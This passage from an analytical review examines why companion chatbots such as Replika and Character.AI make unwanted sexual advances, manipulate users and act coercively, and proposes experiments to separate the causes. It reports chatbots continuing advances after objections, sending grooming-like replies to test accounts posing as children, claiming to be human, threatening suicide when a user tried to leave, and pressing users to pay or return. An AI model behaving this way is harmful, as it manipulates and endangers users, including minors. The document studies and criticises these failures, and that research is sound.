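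The study can't show how common any of this is, because it had 16 volunteers, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted publicly about their relationships. The participants also chose which parts of their logs to share. The study is more useful for showing how an episode unfolded. In both women's accounts, the behaviour continued after a clear objection, as it did in many of the Replika reviews. No participant says in the paper whether they rerolled or rated these replies.

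### Tests with accounts posing as minors

*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* reports on tests of Character.AI that ParentsTogether Action, an American advocacy group, ran with another group, Heat Initiative. Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and spent about 50 hours chatting with 50 characters. They logged 669 harmful replies, an average of one every four and a half minutes.

| Category | Harmful replies | Some of what the category includes |
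|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Sexual activity, flirting, excessive praise |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Claiming to be human, asking for more time together |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 | Threats, promoting drugs, unqualified medical advice |
| Mental health risks | 58 | Unqualified advice about treatment |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Slurs, failing to challenge a stereotype |

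The categories are broad, so the 296 replies in the first row range from praise to simulated sexual activity. Some of the milder behaviour may still be serious when an adult character directs it at a child. But the count doesn't show how many replies were explicit, and the report doesn't give the total number of replies the testers received.

The testers' choices also affected the rate. After a 15-minute chat with each character, they continued with the 26 that offered ideas of their own, took up the user's topics and asked questions. These characters aren't a random sample, though a child might well prefer them too. In some chats the tester raised a sensitive topic or encouraged a romance, and in others the character did so first. A tester who encourages a romance learns whether the character will go along with it, but not how often it would have started one.

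The tests are good evidence that Character.AI's protections failed on accounts registered to minors, even when the tester had stated the child's age in the chat. They are weaker evidence of what an average teenager encountered. Because the accounts were new, months of stored memories couldn't have caused the replies, but the tests provide little other evidence about the cause.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* reached a similar conclusion in April 2025, using accounts modelled on teenagers and adults. Its testers looked for sexual misconduct, physical aggression, manipulation, verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm and several other kinds of harm. Character.AI refused many prompts from the teenage accounts, but the testers still elicited sexual content. To some of them, voice mode seemed to have no protections. These testers were also trying to provoke failures, and the assessment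 gives examples of sexual misconduct but doesn't report how often it occurred.

ParentsTogether Action's report doesn't include a reply from Character.AI to its findings, but it describes measures the company had already announced. In December 2024, Character.AI limited what teenagers could write and what characters could answer, and in March 2025 it offered parents a weekly summary of their child's activity. The testers found that account setup didn't include the parental option, so a teenager had to look for it.

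### Training on fiction

A model trained on a lot of romance fiction may write romance even if no one rewards it, because a compliment early in a love story usually leads to a relationship. One Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' data suspected that Character.AI had trained its model on fan fiction about sex with dubious consent. The user was guessing, but the general idea is reasonable, and Chai did fine-tune its early chatbot on novels.

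A company could test whether training on users' choices makes a model turn neutral scenes sexual by comparing versions from before and after that training. Suppose the earlier version does this in 8% of neutral scenes and the later one in 9%. Fiction, or something else in the original training, would then explain most of the behaviour. If the figures were 2% and 9%, the later training would be the main cause. Later training usually includes other material, so the company would also need to train a copy on everything except the feedback for comparison.

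If fiction alone were the cause, the rate should also stay about the same in later versions trained on the same books. Selection should keep moving the rate in whichever direction the feedback favours, at least for a while.

### Character definitions

Users write the characters on Character.AI, and many of these characters are difficult men. Lee and Joseph analysed 2.1 million English greetings and found that arranged marriages, mafia romances and fights with boyfriends were among the most popular themes. Some greetings cast the user as someone who must win the love of a cold or abusive partner. Two students who didn't know the purpose of the task also compared how powerful the user and the character were in a sample of greetings. The user was less powerful in 43% of their answers and more powerful in 17%.

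Of the characters Lee and Joseph collected, 1.6% had over 80% of all interactions. Kieserman and colleagues found an imbalance of power in 26% of the most popular characters, compared with 16% of a random sample. Average intensity on the site could therefore rise because users moved to more intense characters, even if the model never changed. This is also a kind of user selection, but it works through the choice of character rather than through rerolls or ratings.

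Kieserman and colleagues point out that it is still unclear how much a character's definition affects the conversation. A researcher could test this by running the same possessive and mild characters on an old and a new version of the model, with the same user messages. If possessive characters threatened someone in 30% of chats and mild ones in 5% on both versions, the definitions would matter a great deal and the update would have had no effect. If the figures rose to 40% and 15% on the new version, the update would have made both kinds of character more threatening.

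User-written characters can't explain the complaints about Replika, because the company makes the companions and users pick a relationship from a menu. If a companion set to "brother" still makes sexual advances, either the setting has too little influence on the model or something else is overriding it.

### The user's own messages

Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they receive, so a flirtatious user often gets a flirtatious character. Some Reddit users assumed this fully explained how characters behaved. When someone complained about an aggressive reply, another user asked what that person had done to cause it.

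Imitation could account for part of what the testers saw on Character.AI. ParentsTogether Action published its full transcripts, so someone could check this without new chats by going through the 296 replies in the grooming category and marking whether the tester or the character had introduced romance. If the tester nearly always came first, imitation would be a strong candidate. If the characters often started it, in response to messages about homework or superheroes, there would have to be another cause.

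The persistent advances on Replika are harder to attribute to imitation, because many of those users were saying no. A model that was only imitating them should at least have become more reluctant. Imitation could still be the cause, since an objection to flirting keeps the subject in the conversation history.

To rule out imitation of the user, a researcher could send the same neutral messages to successive versions of a model, then vary the messages while keeping the version fixed. If flirtatious messages double the rate of sexual replies on every version, imitation affects the replies but doesn't explain why one version produces more sexual content than another.

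### Memory and personalisation

Several people in Chen and Hiniker's study said their companions had adapted to them over time. One Replika user felt the app kept records and personalised itself, which made her more attached to it. Another participant was moved when her companion mentioned a small detail from days earlier.

An app's memory could gradually make a relationship more intense. If the app stores a note that the user and the character kissed, the next chat starts from there. Memory could also preserve the effect of rerolling, if a summary of the scene the user kept carries over to the next chat. To the user, this would look just like a model that had learned to be more sexual.

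The simplest check is to delete the memory and send the same messages again. If the sexual replies stop, the stored notes were responsible, although the user's earlier rerolls may have influenced those notes. If a brand-new account gets the same replies, the cause must be in the model, the character or the app's instructions. The 79 Replika reviews about early advances and the tests with new Character.AI accounts suggest this second explanation.

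### Selling subscriptions

A company might also make a character flirt to sell subscriptions. In 93 of the Replika reviews (11.6%), users complained that the chatbot started something romantic or sexual and then asked them to pay to continue. Users also made 106 complaints about unwanted photos. Some received a blurred picture, apparently of a nude or someone in underwear, followed by an offer of the premium plan.

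The company must have built the payment screen and the blurring, so training on ratings can't fully explain these cases. *AI-induced sexual harassment* also found Replika advertisements from summer 2024 that promoted flirting, roleplay and provocative selfies. These show that the company was selling romance, at least by then, but they don't prove that anyone told the model to make advances to people who had asked for a friend.

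The timing of the complaints supports a link to the photo feature. The monthly share of reviews containing harassment complaints rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies. It peaked at 2.97% in December 2022, when male avatars began sending erotic selfies. (One passage in the paper dates the peak to December 2023, but the data end two months earlier.) Complaints fell after the company restricted erotic roleplay in early 2023.

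However, the sales explanation doesn't fit every report. Some users who had already paid for a sibling or mentor relationship still received advances. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a ChatGPT user said his companion had started flirting before they were a couple, and a woman who used Claude and Gemini said hers had begun their romance by thanking her as its "human partner" in an essay. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants, and romance isn't the main thing their makers sell.

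Chen and Hiniker conclude that companion apps "are designed to hold onto their users". They interviewed users but not the people who built the apps, so their evidence is limited to how the apps behaved. For example, a woman who used the app BIMOBIMO said that quarrels with her AI boyfriend used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with him. The company may have planned this, but a model that had learned to quarrel from romance novels would also use up her free messages.

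Researchers could look for deliberate design by sending identical messages from free and paying accounts. Sexual advances that arrive at a fixed point in the chat, or stop after a purchase, would suggest a sales script. A model trained on everyone's ratings should respond to both accounts in the same way unless its input includes which one has paid.

Design and selection can also overlap. If a company keeps whichever version of a character sells more subscriptions, it is selecting by purchases instead of by rerolls or ratings. Telling these causes apart would require the company's records of what it measured and rewarded.

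### Violence and coercion

There is much less evidence about violence. *AI-induced sexual harassment* covered only sexual complaints. The 98 replies in ParentsTogether Action's violence category include offers of drugs and bad medical advice, so fewer than 98 were violent, but the report doesn't say how many. Kieserman and colleagues found that violent characters were more often written to hurt the user than to be hurt by the user, but they didn't compare complaints about too much violence with complaints about too little. We therefore can't assume that users feel the same way about violence as they do about sex, especially since some want a crueller villain and have no interest in romance.

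A character's definition is an especially plausible cause of violence, because a story about a mafia boss needs some menace. The test with possessive and mild characters would show how much of the violence comes from the definition. Including characters with no reason to be violent, such as a baker or a librarian, would also help. If they became more threatening from one version to the next, their definitions and the genre would be poor explanations.

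Coercion need not be sexual or physically violent. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had a partner on Character.AI that insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based the partner on a character with a mental illness from a book she hadn't read, which could explain a lot of this behaviour. Another woman who used Character.AI said that her companion became jealous of her real boyfriend, so she started calling her boyfriend her best friend to placate it.

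The choice of feedback label could matter more for coercion than for sex. Someone who receives a suicide threat will probably write back, even if only out of fear, so a reward model that predicts whether the user will reply could learn to score threats highly. But the woman in this case left and said she was scared to try another AI relationship, so a reward model that predicted whether she would return next month might have learned to score threats low. Star ratings would probably have counted against the threat too.

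To test whether rerolls and ratings lead characters to plead with or threaten users who are leaving, a company could score such replies and polite farewells with reward models trained on different labels. If none of the models scores the coercive replies higher, fiction or the character definition becomes a more likely cause.

Messages that arrive after the user has left need a separate explanation. The jealous companion sent notifications to its user while she was visiting her boyfriend, and ParentsTogether Action's testers got notifications and emails urging them to return. Rerolls and ratings apply to replies within a chat, but the company decides whether to contact an absent user. Training could still influence the wording if the model writes the message.

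### No public record of versions and feedback together

No public study appears to track both the intensity of a roleplay model's replies across versions and the feedback that trained each version. Without one, it is hard to say how much of any change came from users' choices.

The Replika timeline is the closest evidence for sexual content, but it tracks complaints rather than replies. Complaints can rise because the app has attracted new users or because news coverage has given people a name for what bothered them. Several changes also happened close together. Complaints had already increased around 2020, as Replika came to rely more on language models and probably less on human-written replies. *AI-induced sexual harassment* suggests that the later move to an in-house model may also have contributed. But that model differed from GPT-3 in more than its use of feedback, so the timing can't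 isolate the effect of feedback.

Meta's and Chai's accounts have the opposite gap, because they describe the feedback but not how intense the replies became.

A company that kept its old models could fill the gap fairly cheaply. It would run each version on the same few hundred characters, with the same user messages and no stored memories, and measure sexual, violent and coercive replies separately. It would then check whether replies became more sexual after the training rounds in which feedback most favoured sexual replies. It would also have to train a copy of at least one version without the feedback, to rule out new training text as the cause.
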